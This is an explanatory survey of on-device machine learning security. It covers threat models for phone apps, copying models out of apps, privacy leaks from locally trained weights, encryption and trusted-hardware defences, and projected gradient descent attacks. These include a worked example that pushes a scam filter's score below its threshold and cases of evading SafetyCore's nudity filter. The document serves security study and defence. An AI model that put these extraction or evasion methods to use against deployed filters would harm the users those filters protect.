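# On-device machine learning with local adversarial training and the threat model of mobile AI applications

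## What a threat model is, and what changes when learning moves to a phone

On-device machine learning means running a model on a phone or other personal device instead of sending the user's data to a server. Phones already use such models to sort text messages, recognise faces, suggest the next word and blur unwanted pictures. Developers choose this for privacy and speed, and because it works without a connection. Some apps also train the model on the phone to adapt it to the user. The phone could also run a defence called adversarial training, in which it would generate attacks on its own model and train the model to withstand them. Each of these steps puts something on the user's device that the developer would otherwise keep on its own machines, which may change who can attack the app and what those attackers know.

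A threat model states what needs protecting, from whom, and what those attackers know and can do. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) defines one for the models that Apple builds into its operating systems. It distinguishes three attackers: an ordinary app confined to its sandbox (the compartment in which the operating system runs each app), someone with root (administrative) control of the phone, and a remote attacker who can only send texts, emails or media that one of Apple's models will process. It excludes Apple insiders and corrupted models delivered through Apple's own update channels.

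Such choices determine what counts as a vulnerability. The same team found that loading one of Apple's hand-gesture models crashed the program loading it. Apple reproduced the crash but declined to treat it as a security flaw because it affects only that program. The researchers agreed.

A threat model should also state the attacker's aim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts aims into disrupting a system's availability, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information, which includes both people's data and the model itself.

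### Weights, gradients and levels of access

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as the probability that the picture is a scam, through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, which are called weights. Anyone who has the weights and the plan of the layers has the model. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's answer is on an example, and its gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Each training step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L, where η is a small step size, and so moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

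*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains how an attacker can use the same calculation against the model. The attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows which pixels to change to increase the error. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, written ε. A success rate reported without its ε means little, because with no limit an attacker could fool a classifier by replacing the picture with a different one.

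Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against it, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Researchers measure the benefit as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In local adversarial training, the user's device computes the attacks and the weight updates.

Computing an exact gradient requires the model's weights, so attacks differ considerably depending on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows part of the model or a closely related one, such as the public model the developer started from. NIST's definition of white-box also requires knowledge of the training data, so someone who copied a model from a phone but never saw its training set would be a grey-box attacker. Most research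 on phones uses a looser definition, in which having the whole model counts as white-box access.

Attackers who know less about a model can still attack it with adversarial examples made against a different model. These examples often work on both, an effect called transfer, and they tend to transfer better the more alike the two models are.

### Three things that can move to the phone

Most on-device machine learning only runs a finished model. Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT*, a guide to the company's software for running models on phones, describes how an app can also train them. An ordinary LiteRT model typically exposes a single function, which runs it, while a trainable one exposes four, which train it on new examples, run it, save the new weights and restore them later. The training function computes gradients inside the app, and the app can keep the new weights in its own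 storage. In Google's example, a clothing-recognition app gets better at recognizing shoes for a user who is interested in them.

Apple offers something similar in Core ML, its framework for on-device models. According to Apple's *Model Personalization*, an app can update a suitable Core ML model on the user's device while the app runs. (InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) reported that Core ML now has an official successor, Core AI.) Either way, the result is a personalised model, with weights adapted to a single user or device. Developers can also leave a very large model fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour.

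Training on the phone is a broader idea than federated learning, although *On-Device Learning*, a textbook chapter, treats the two as synonyms. In federated learning, devices compute updates on their own data, and a server combines the updates into a shared model and sends it back to the devices. The chapter's example is Gboard, Google's keyboard. Purely local training has no such server, and each phone keeps its own model. This makes a large difference to security, because a federated system gives a malicious participant a way to influence everyone's model and, in its basic form, also resets every phone to the same weights.

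To generate attacks on the phone, the app must also carry code that searches for inputs on which its model fails, together with the ε that bounds the search. The usual methods need gradients with respect to the input, which common phone model formats do not natively provide. Guyomard and colleagues had to convert the model they studied before they could compute any. An app that performs adversarial training locally would already contain the code to compute these gradients.

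In the table below, "holder" means whoever controls a phone with the app installed. The entries assume that the developer has added no special protection.

| Activity and place | Who can read | Who can query | Who can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the model on a server | The operator | Users, through an interface that the operator can limit and log | The operator |
| Running it on a phone | The holder: weights and structure | The holder, without limit and unobserved | The holder, on that phone |
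| Training the model on a server | The operator: data, gradients, weights | Users, once the operator releases a version | The operator; outsiders who supply training data |
| Training it on a phone | The holder: the user's examples, gradients, old and new weights | The holder, before and after each update | The holder; anyone whose content becomes a training example |
| Generating attacks on a server | The operator: attack code, ε, attacked examples | The operator | The operator |
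| Generating them on a phone | The holder: the same items | The holder, who can run the attack code at will | The holder, who can weaken it or switch it off |

A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the main operating system, can change some of these entries. A model inside it can stay hidden even from software that controls the rest of the phone. Secure memory is scarce, so many designs put only the most sensitive parts of a model there. In *SoK*, a survey of mobile AI security, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list 19 such designs and name model theft as the attack they mitigate. Hiding the model does not by itself stop a doctored picture, because it arrives by the same route as any other picture.

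The evidence for the table's rows is uneven. Huang and colleagues found that existing research deals solely with models that phones can run but cannot retrain, and they leave the security of on-device training to future work. For *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) screened 260 publications, kept 61, and excluded training by design. Even for models that phones don't retrain, they found no defence paper aimed at adversarial attacks, although roughly a third of the attack papers covered them. Much of the evidence about local adversarial training on phones therefore has to come from related research, such as work on model theft from apps and adversarial training on other hardware.

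### A scam filter and an identity check

Two imaginary apps show how much depends on whom the model protects.

A scam-image filter checks pictures that arrive by message and hides the ones it classifies as fraudulent, such as forged parcel notices and fake bank letters. It learns from its owner's corrections. The owner is the protected party, and the attackers are the people who send the fraudulent pictures.

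One real example is SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024, which lets Google Messages blur images in which a model on the phone detects nudity. Guyomard and colleagues copied that model from a phone and used it to alter images so that they bypassed detection. They also describe the opposite attack, which makes the filter blur a harmless picture. Apple's phones have a comparable filter for text messages, and a sender may not need an adversarial example to get past it. Agyemang and colleagues wrote ten phishing messages, and Apple's classifiers labelled eight or nine of them "Transactional" unaltered. The sample was small, and the test recorded the model's label rather than where the phone would have filed the message.

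The other app is a bank's identity check. When somebody opens an account or sends a large sum, the app films their face, a model on the phone checks whether a live person is present and whether the face matches the identity document, and the bank acts on the result. The parties to protect are the bank and any customer a fraudster might impersonate, and the possible attacker is whoever holds the phone. That person controls what the camera records and can practise attacks in private. They may not need to fool the model if they can change its result before it reaches the bank.

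Moving the learning to the phone therefore has different consequences for each app. The phone's owner has every reason to correct the scam filter honestly. In the identity check, local training would use data from the person under suspicion, and local adversarial training would rely on a device that this person controls to harden the check.

Huang and colleagues consider attacks through a model's inputs less practical than attacks on the model file, because phone users normally control those inputs. Neither the scam filter nor the identity check fits this reasoning well, since strangers choose the pictures that reach the filter, and the user who controls the identity check's input may be the attacker.

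### The attackers

A remote sender who wants to get a picture past the filter on somebody else's phone can only send things to that phone, which Agyemang and colleagues rank as the weakest capability in their threat model. But the sender can install the same app on their own phone, copy the model from it, and test pictures against the copy for as long as they like. If all copies of the app contain the same model, the sender has white-box knowledge of the model on the other phone without needing access to that phone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, call this a cross-node attack.

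A competitor wants the model itself, to reuse it without paying for the data and training behind it. Obtaining a model's weights, or a working imitation of the model, without permission is called model extraction. The competitor doesn't need access to a victim's phone, because they can install the app on their own phone.

The harm malware can do on a victim's phone depends on its privileges. Malware confined to its own sandbox normally cannot open another app's private files. With root access, it can read the examples the model learned from, replace the weights or alter the results. Agyemang and colleagues also distinguish levels of root access, because on a stock Apple phone even an attacker with root cannot write to the sealed part of the system, where many of Apple's own models are stored, without also gaining control of how the phone starts up.

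The phone's owner has physical possession of the device, has unlimited time and can install a modified version of the app. An owner who breaks the scam filter mainly harms themselves. But the owner is the best-equipped attacker against the bank's check, and a thief who can unlock a stolen phone has many of the same advantages.

### Five claims to test

Five claims about on-device learning are relevant to these attackers. Some could be true and others false. For example, a model might become harder to fool while every phone still carries the same copy, or the copies might diverge without any of them becoming robust.

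1. Phones give attackers the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues hold that anyone with physical or privileged software access to a device can copy the complete model from its storage. Huang and colleagues are more cautious, because custom encryption and unusual software frameworks can stand between finding a model and recovering a complete, working copy.

2. Local adversarial training makes the model harder to fool. *Lorica* (2025), a paper on adversarial training across many separate clients, gives a reason for doubt: a client that trains alone does well on classes of which it has many examples and fails on rare or unseen ones. A phone whose owner has received three scam pictures has little to train on.

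3. Local training makes copies differ, so attacks stop carrying over from one phone to another. In a preliminary test on a small network, Zhang and colleagues found that existing defences gave no effective protection once the attacker held an identical copy, except for retraining the model with different settings. Their retraining set out to produce different models. Personalisation would have to produce enough difference as a side effect.

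4. A model that can learn can be taught wrongly. Poisoning means corrupting what a model learns by feeding it chosen training data or updates. It overlaps with tampering, which is changing a model, the software around it or its results without permission. Agyemang and colleagues found eleven model bundles in Apple's systems marked as updatable, and they point out that nothing separates the intended replacement of weights from tampering.

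5. The operating system can protect what an app cannot. An operating-system model service is a model that the system itself stores and runs, and that apps can use only through an interface. The system can keep such a model on a sealed volume or inside a trusted execution environment, which few app developers can arrange for themselves. SafetyCore is a system service too, however, and Guyomard and colleagues found its model by searching the files that the service had downloaded.

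## Copying a model from a phone, and what a locally trained copy reveals

*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sorts published attacks on models inside apps into four groups, by where the attacker finds the information: in the app's files, in the phone's memory while the model runs, in physical traces such as timing and power use, or in the model's answers. An attacker can easily read the files and memory when the model is on a phone, but would have to break in first if it were on a server. The model's answers are available in both places.

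### Four routes to the model

The simplest way to obtain a model is to copy its file. Anyone can download an app, unpack it and look for a model without special privileges, and a program can repeat this across thousands of apps. When an app fetches its model after installation, as SafetyCore does, the attacker searches the storage of a phone they control. Models are fairly easy to recognise because, as Guyomard and colleagues explain, most apps run them with one of a few standard libraries, each of which expects a distinctive file format.

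Compression doesn't hide the weights either. Developers often shrink a model by quantisation, which stores each weight w as a small integer q = round(w/s + z), where s is a scale and z an offset. The phone needs s and z to run the model, so developers ship both with the model, and anyone who has them can approximate w as s(q − z). The error is at most s/2, unless w fell outside the range that the integers cover. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt SafetyCore's weights this way and observed no significant differences between the quantised model and the rebuilt one.

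A developer can encrypt the model file, but the phone normally has to decrypt it before running the model. An attacker with administrative control of the phone can copy the model from memory as it loads. This is slower than copying files, because somebody has to operate each app until it uses its model.

An attacker who can't reach the weights can still imitate the model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training a substitute on the pairs. Some of these attacks were first used against cloud services, but they also work on phones. A server's operator can limit the number of queries, look for suspicious patterns and return misleading answers to unusual inputs. Nayan and colleagues report that one defence based on misleading answers cut the accuracy of the attacker's imitation to 14.3%. They doubt that imitation is practical on small devices, because even 10,000 queries would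 noticeably raise power consumption and a defender might block the attacker. But their objection depends on the device belonging to the victim. An attacker querying an app on their own phone can plug it in and take as long as they like.

A running model also leaves physical traces, because its layers affect how long a calculation takes, which parts of the processor's fast memory it uses and how much power it draws. Researchers have used these traces to infer a model's structure and sometimes its weights. Most of these attacks require either a program running on the same hardware as the model or a measuring instrument close to it. Nayan and colleagues tried two of them. They reproduced the published results of one, but it failed on models from real apps, and they couldn't run their models through the other at all.

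| Route | What the attacker needs | Who can use it on a phone | Does it work against a server? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the file | The app, or the storage of a phone that has it | Anyone who can install the app | Only after a break-in |
| Reading memory | Administrative control of a phone running the app | The phone's holder; malware with root access | Only after a break-in |
| Imitating through queries | A way to send inputs and see outputs | The phone's holder; malware that can call the model | Yes, subject to the operator's limits |
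| Reading physical traces | A program on the same hardware, or instruments | The phone's holder; malware on the phone | Sometimes, if the attacker's program shares the machine |

The competitor and the remote sender from the previous section need access to a victim's phone only if the victim's copy differs from the one the developer shipped.

### What the app-store counts measure

To measure the file route, Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps dated 2020 or later from AndroZoo, a research archive. A scanner called ModelXRay found about 16,500 models in them, of which about 3,000 were distinct. It could extract 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, in unencrypted form.

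These are percentages of models, not apps. An app with three models counts three times, and the great majority of the 210,000 apps aren't counted, because the scanner found no model in them. The two figures differ because models that recur in many apps are unprotected more often than models that appear once. Some of the recurring models may be public ones that nobody had any reason to hide, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often developers leave their own work exposed.

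Nayan and colleagues also found that the success rate rose over the four years they covered, although more defences had become available. Their results are in line with a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, who built ModelXRay for it and found that between 34% and 76% of models had no protection, depending on the app store. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, says the same study found that 41% of machine learning *apps* left their models unprotected and that 66% of the protected models could still be extracted. It is easy to lose track of whether such figures count apps or models when one paper cites another.

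There is less evidence on reading memory, and it is less consistent. Nayan and colleagues tried to capture ten randomly chosen encrypted models with an existing tool and obtained no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted the monitoring software, some never ran their models, some required a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps required a local bank account. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on marking models so that their owners can recognise stolen copies, reports a pilot study in which the same approach failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some of the captured models lacked the information needed to use them, and some apps decrypted their models with unfamiliar code that the tool missed.

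Researchers who want to process apps in bulk face obstacles that a determined attacker may not. The need for a local bank account stopped Nayan and colleagues, but a fraudster trying to defeat a bank's identity check may already have an account there.

A more recent result suggests that models can be extracted from many apps. The THEMIS tool has to take a model out of an app, rewrite some of its weights and put it back. Huang and colleagues report that it succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, or 81%. Some of the failures were due to protection against modified apps, so the tool may have been able to read the model in more than 81% of the apps. All 403 apps were already known to use machine learning.

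Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 files and bundles of Apple's own models, but that total includes copies of the same model from different devices and system versions. Their test also accepted some weight files in which every sampled value was identical. Excluding those files reduces the amount of exposed data from about 370 to 177 mebibytes.

The first of the five claims, that phones give attackers the model, is therefore mostly right about unencrypted files and less certain about encrypted ones. To use the file, an attacker still has to work out what input the model expects and what its outputs mean, which is easiest when the model does something common, such as reading bank cards.

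### What local training adds to a copy

A competitor gains little from one user's personalised model, because a fresh installation of the app already contains the version the developer paid to train. The personalised weights matter because they depend on the user's data.

Each training step subtracts η∇L from the weights. Someone who has both the shipped weights and the personalised ones can subtract the shipped from the personalised. After a single step, the difference is −η∇L, a multiple of the gradient on the user's own example.

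When a layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers a, by a table of weights W, the gradient with respect to W for one example is δaᵀ, where δ lists how fast the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. Every row of this gradient is a multiplied by some number, so the difference between the two copies reveals the layer's input, up to its overall scale. If this is the model's first layer, that input is the user's picture or message. If the app trains only the model's last layers, the input is the model's internal summary of the picture, which usually contains less detail.

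After many training steps on many examples, the gradients add up and become much harder to separate. But the attacker always knows the model's starting weights, because anyone can install the app. By contrast, a company that trains a model on its own servers never has to publish the version that existed before training on a particular person's data.

Attackers can also learn about training data less directly, through membership inference, which means determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Shokri and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2017, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026). The attacker trains several imitation models on data they control and records how confident each model is about examples it trained on and examples it didn't. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds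 of example apart by the model's confidence, and applies it to the target model's answers. This works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have partly memorised. In 2018 Yeom and colleagues linked the attacker's advantage to overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on new data.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 pictures, and a phone trained its model on ten of them. An attack that recognises half of the training pictures but also wrongly flags 10% of the others would pick out five correct pictures and 99 wrong ones, so a flag would be weak evidence that a picture was used in training. If the attack wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, it would pick out the same five correct pictures and about one wrong one. Researchers therefore report how many training records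 an attack finds at a very low rate of false alarms, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains. They also use membership inference to set an upper limit on how well other privacy attacks could work, since an attacker who can't tell whether a record was present is unlikely to reconstruct it.

Personalised models seem likely to do badly on this measure, because a phone has few examples and training repeatedly on a small set encourages memorisation. Apps also often adapt only a model's last layers, and *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) found that membership inference tends to be stronger when the attacker can see those layers. But a model that receives only a few small updates may not memorise much.

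Model inversion means working backwards from a model's answer to the inputs, or their sensitive features, that the model associates with it. Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Preserving Server-Side Privacy of On-Device Models*, tested it on a model that chooses which marketing offer to show a customer. They trained the model on 30,000 browsing sessions from a telecommunications retailer and converted it to run on devices. For each offer, their attack started from a random input and adjusted it until the model was certain to choose that offer. The attack recovered the full set of links between customer features and offers in about 0.05 seconds. Sending random queries instead took 1.5 seconds, or about 55 seconds when the attacker didn't know which of the available features the model used.

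The secrets in this experiment belonged to the company, and the researchers hadn't trained the model on the phone user's data. The result therefore shows how quickly someone with unlimited access can query a model, but not how much a personalised model reveals about the phone's user. *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) addresses a closer case, although in federated learning a server also takes part in the training. The argument for serious leakage from a locally trained phone model so far depends mainly on the mathematics above and on tests of other models.

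### Whose loss is it?

Local training doesn't stop people from copying the developer's model, because anyone who installs the app can still get the shipped version. It also creates a privacy risk for the user, though far fewer people can exploit it. An attacker needs that user's locally trained weights or the ability to query that user's model, and installing the app on another phone provides neither.

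Attackers who can reach the weights can often read the user's data directly. Malware with root access, for example, can read messages and photographs, so it has little reason to reconstruct them from a model. Personalised weights matter most when they outlast the data or leave the phone without it. A user might delete a conversation while the model that learned from it stays on the phone. The weights might also be copied to a backup, or sent to a server that combines updates from many users, while the original examples stay on the device.

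The two example apps would leak different information. For the scam filter, membership inference could show whether its owner had corrected the filter's decision on a particular picture. The attacker would need to have the picture already, as its sender would, and would usually learn little. The leak could be more serious if the owner had restored a private photograph that the filter had hidden by mistake. The identity check would learn from its user's face. If part of its model came to represent that person, an attacker could use model inversion to try to recover their facial features, which they can't replace as they could a password.

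Researchers have paid more attention to the developer's loss. In the literature Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of the attack papers concerned intellectual property, but half of the defences did. Those defences can also protect a user's weights if they still work after the weights change.

### Encryption and obfuscation

Encrypting a model file adds little delay. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds with AES, a standard encryption method. They consider encryption highly effective at stopping an attacker who scans thousands of apps for readable models. It does much less against someone who concentrates on one app. Some developers have shipped the key in the same package as the model, and in the 2021 study Sun and colleagues recovered models from memory even when developers had applied three layers of encryption.

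Obfuscation is meant to keep a model hard to understand even after an attacker obtains it. A tool might rename the model's parts, add useless layers, or disguise the weights so that they work only in combination with other disguised parts. Other designs make a stolen copy useless by withholding a key or a few essential weights. Huang and colleagues collected the following results from the published designs.

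| Design | Method | Reported protection | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelObfuscator | Renames parts and adds misleading structure | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% more delay, 20% more memory, and an app 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger |
| DynaMO | Disguises weights and pairs operations that undo the disguise | Share of weights extracted falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
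| MMGuard | Ties the model to one app with a key and an integrity check | Copied or altered models stop working | Start-up takes 50–69% longer; it worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| NNSplitter | Keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware | Accuracy without those weights falls to 10% | Secure storage, and a step to restore the weights |

It's hard to rank these designs because the researchers measured different things against different attackers. A low similarity score doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to recover the model. ModelObfuscator was vulnerable to attackers who watch the model run, and DynaMO was a response to that. Huang and colleagues think all obfuscation shares this limit. The phone must compute the original model's answers, so the information needed to compute them has to come together somewhere while the model runs.

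### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment can hide that moment from the rest of the phone. On most phones, this environment is TrustZone, which Arm builds into its processors. The strongest arrangement is to run the whole model inside it. Huang and colleagues report that TZ-LLM, which does this for language models, delays the first piece of output by 5.2–28.3% and slows the rest by 1.3–4.9%, compared with running the model unprotected.

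If a design protects only part of the model, an attacker can study the rest, which often runs on faster processors outside the protected area. In one common scheme, the phone disguises its private weights before handing them to an unprotected processor. ArrowMatch, an attack on such schemes for language models, recovered private weights by comparing the disguised ones with those of the public model the developer had started from. The same researchers designed ArrowCloak to resist this comparison, but it takes 46% longer than running the model without any disguise. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports breaking ArrowCloak by using low-rank structure, which means that a large table of numbers can be written as the product of much smaller ones.

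This contest matters for local training because every personalised model is very similar to a public one, the model that came with the app. That public model would be almost ideal for an attack that needs a similar model for comparison.

These designs are also hard to get running on ordinary apps. Nayan and colleagues reproduced ShadowNet, which splits a model between TrustZone and a faster unprotected processor, using the small networks its designers had tested. They couldn't test it on the models they had collected from real apps, and preparing a model for it took a lot of manual work.

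### Why changing weights are harder to seal

A developer can prepare a fixed model once, on a powerful computer, and check the result before releasing it. If the weights change on the phone, the phone has to redo some of that preparation after each update.

MMGuard checks a model's integrity by comparing it with a stored fingerprint when the app starts, and stops if they differ. A legitimate update would change the fingerprint just as tampering does. The app could calculate a new fingerprint after each training session, but an attacker who controlled the app could then use the same process to approve a tampered model.

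Selective encryption has a similar problem. *TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of encryption by protecting only the weights that would help an imitator most. It scores each block of weights by how strongly the model's loss and outputs respond to changes in it, then searches for an encrypted set S that satisfies A(S) ≤ A₀ + 3%, where A(S) is the accuracy of an attacker's imitation when S is encrypted and A₀ is its accuracy when all the weights are encrypted. In tests, encrypting between 4.89% and 15.92% of the weights was enough, depending on the network. For one network, decryption fell from 58% of the total running time to 2.76%, measured on a prototype processor rather than a phone.

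The search requires training imitation models to measure how well an attacker would do, and Min and colleagues run it once for each model and dataset. Local training could change which weights matter, and a phone could hardly repeat the search after every update. The original choice of weights might remain good enough after small updates, but Min and colleagues tested only fixed weights, so their results don't show whether it would.

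Training also uses more of the scarce secure memory. A layer with a million weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, occupies 4 megabytes. Its gradient takes another 4 megabytes, and the phone must keep the layer's intermediate results until it has calculated that gradient.

Two published designs show that a trusted execution environment can protect a model's weights during training. *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers* (2019) describes retraining a small image-recognition network on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, with 16 mebibytes of secure memory. The last layers ran inside TrustZone and the others ran outside it. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) presents GradSec, which protects the weights, inputs, outputs and gradients of chosen layers during training. GradSec is meant to stop someone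 who controls a device participating in federated learning from using the gradients to infer private data.

Changing weights are harder to protect, but how much harder depends on the method. Fingerprints and carefully selected encryption rely on the model staying the same. A trusted execution environment can handle updates if it has enough memory.

To save room in the trusted execution environment, an app could put only a personalised model's last layers or an adapter inside it, and leave the other shipped layers unprotected and unchanged. The exposed layers would then contain nothing about the user. Anyone who copied the app would still get most of the developer's model, but they could get the same layers from other phones anyway. A design called TEESlice already divides models into a public base and small private parts, although it does so to protect a developer's finished model.

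Local adversarial training would make this arrangement harder to maintain. To generate an attack, the phone needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which it calculates by working backwards through the whole model. At every step, the protected layers would have to send error signals to the unprotected ones, and those signals depend on the weights that are supposed to stay hidden.

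Sealing the weights still leaves the model's answers available, and Shokri's method of membership inference needs only those answers. A thief who can unlock the phone, or malware that can call the model, could therefore try it without access to the weights. An app can make this harder by returning only a label, such as "scam", without a confidence score, but some membership inference attacks work with labels alone.

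## Crafting malicious inputs with a copied model

An attacker who has copied an app's model can try thousands of versions of a picture on it and send a victim only one that works.

### How the attack works

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from an ordinary input x₀ and repeats this step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, y is its correct label and L is the loss. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one entry per pixel value. The sign function reduces each entry to +1, −1 or 0, which gives the direction to move that value, and α is the distance it moves in one step. Π, the projection in the method's name, brings any value that has moved more than ε from where it started back to that limit. In a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with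 that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

A very small scam filter shows why this works. Suppose the filter takes three numbers computed from a picture, multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds up the results and subtracts 0.8. If the score is above zero, it labels the picture "scam". For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the score is

2(0.5) − 1(0.2) + 3(0.1) − 0.8 = 0.3

so the label is "scam". The sender wants a lower score. Because the score is a weighted sum, its gradient with respect to the inputs is just the list of weights, (2, −1, 3). The sender should therefore decrease the first and third inputs and increase the second. With ε = 0.1, the best change is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which gives

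2(0.4) − 1(0.3) + 3(0.0) − 0.8 = −0.3

The score has fallen by 0.6, and the label is now "not scam".

The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6, so any ε above 0.05 would have been enough. The sum grows with the number of inputs. A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 inputs, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the score.

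A single step finds the best attack on this filter because its gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so PGD takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time.

The example limits the change to each input value separately, which researchers call an ℓ∞ budget. Other researchers limit the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The change above has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.17, so ε values from different papers often can't be compared directly.

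### Is a model on a phone open to white-box attack?

Having the model file does not always let an attacker run PGD on it. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) found 245 distinct models in 62,583 apps and assumed an attacker much like the remote sender. Existing attack methods worked directly on 16 of the models (6.53%). With the team's own tool, AdvDroid, the number rose to 116 (47.35%).

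| What the attacker had to do first | Models | Successfully attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21 | 16 |
| Work out how the app prepares inputs | 156 | 80 |
| Capture the decrypted model while the app runs | 27 | 7 |
| Send queries through the running app | 41 | 13 |

Existing methods could run unchanged on only 21 models, and they defeated 16 of those, so the 6.53% figure is not evidence that the models were robust.

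AdvDroid traced the apps' code to work out what they did before and after running their models, and most of the improvement came from this. An app may first shrink a picture and rescale its colours, and an attacker who does this differently is attacking a different input from the one the model receives. The model's output may also be only a number, whose meaning is given in the app's code.

An attack counted as successful only if at least one of nine methods fooled the model on 80% of the sampled pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, or about 6% of the full brightness range. If the best method fooled the model on 70% of them, the attack would count as a failure, although a scammer might need only one picture to get through.

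One of the models, which appeared in 19 social and video apps, detected unsuitable pictures. Deng and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog so that the model labelled it unsuitable, although this took an ε of 0.14, more than twice the limit in their main tests.

### Models that can't compute gradients

An attacker who can read every weight may still be unable to calculate a gradient. TensorFlow Lite, which Google now calls LiteRT, normally packages a model with only the operations it needs to produce an answer. It leaves out the backward pass, which calculates gradients by working back through the layers from the error in the answer. Quantised models often round their intermediate results as well as their weights, so a tiny change in the input usually produces no change in the output, and the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere.

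Researchers first got around this with related models. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, extracted 267 models from Android apps and found that developers had built many of them from public models, which anyone can download in a form that lets them compute gradients. The researchers made adversarial examples against the public originals, tried them on ten apps and reported success against all ten, though only 23% of the examples fooled the apps' models. That was still over three times the rate for attacks made without knowing the original.

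Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, added a step by comparing an app's model with its public original to see which layers the developer had retrained. They then retrained the public model in the same way to distinguish the class they wanted to attack from everything else. The attack worked on 38 of 53 apps (71.7%). They called it grey-box because, although they had the app's weights, they couldn't use them to compute gradients.

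At that time, Deng and colleagues considered it impossible to turn a TensorFlow Lite model back into its original form. Two years later, in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) achieved something nearly as useful by converting such models to PyTorch, a framework that can compute gradients. Of 244 TensorFlow Lite models from Google Play apps, existing tools converted 16, while the team's own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%). REOM turns rounded weights back into ordinary decimals and replaces phone-specific operations with standard equivalents. The other 18 models contained operations it couldn't match. On nine models with suitable test pictures, each rebuilt version's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's.

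The paper's best-known result is that attack success rose from 10.23% to 89.03%. Both figures come from a single model, which sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large public image collection. The 89.03% is for an ℓ2 budget of 0.01, and the 10.23% is for a budget of 1.0, a hundred times larger. Tsiatsikas and colleagues repeat them in their 2026 review as a comparison between white-box attacks and "regular" black-box ones, but the less successful attack wasn't purely black-box, since it used a retrained public model like Huang and Chen's.

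Zhou and colleagues also report results at equal budgets. The table shows four of their nine models under PGD, where any wrong label counts as a success.

| Model's task | Rebuilt model, ε = 0.01 | Related model, ε = 0.01 | Rebuilt model, ε = 1.0 | Related model, ε = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet categories | 89.03% | 4.56% | 99.65% | 10.23% |
| Plants | 72.31% | 2.64% | 99.92% | 41.40% |
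| Skin cancer | 1.91% | 0% | 100% | 3.02% |
| Sign language | 0.60% | 0% | 100% | 12.42% |

Gradients help a great deal, but 89% isn't typical of the smaller budget. At the larger budget, attacks using the rebuilt models succeeded at least 96% of the time on all nine, while those using the related models succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time.

The larger budget may better indicate what a remote sender could do. Ordinary picture files store each colour value at one of 256 levels, so a change much smaller than one level disappears when the sender saves the picture. Further processing can remove more of the attack. Deng and colleagues tried two methods, compressing the pictures and replacing some of their pixels, on 20 real models, and attack success fell by 17% on average.

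Targeted attacks succeeded less often. On the ImageNet model with a budget of 0.1, PGD produced a wrong label 96.14% of the time, but produced the attacker's chosen label only 15.93% of the time. The scam filter has only two labels, so a scammer succeeds whenever it mislabels a scam message. A fraudster at the bank's identity check needs the model to accept their face as one particular customer's, which is closer to a targeted attack.

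### What later work adds

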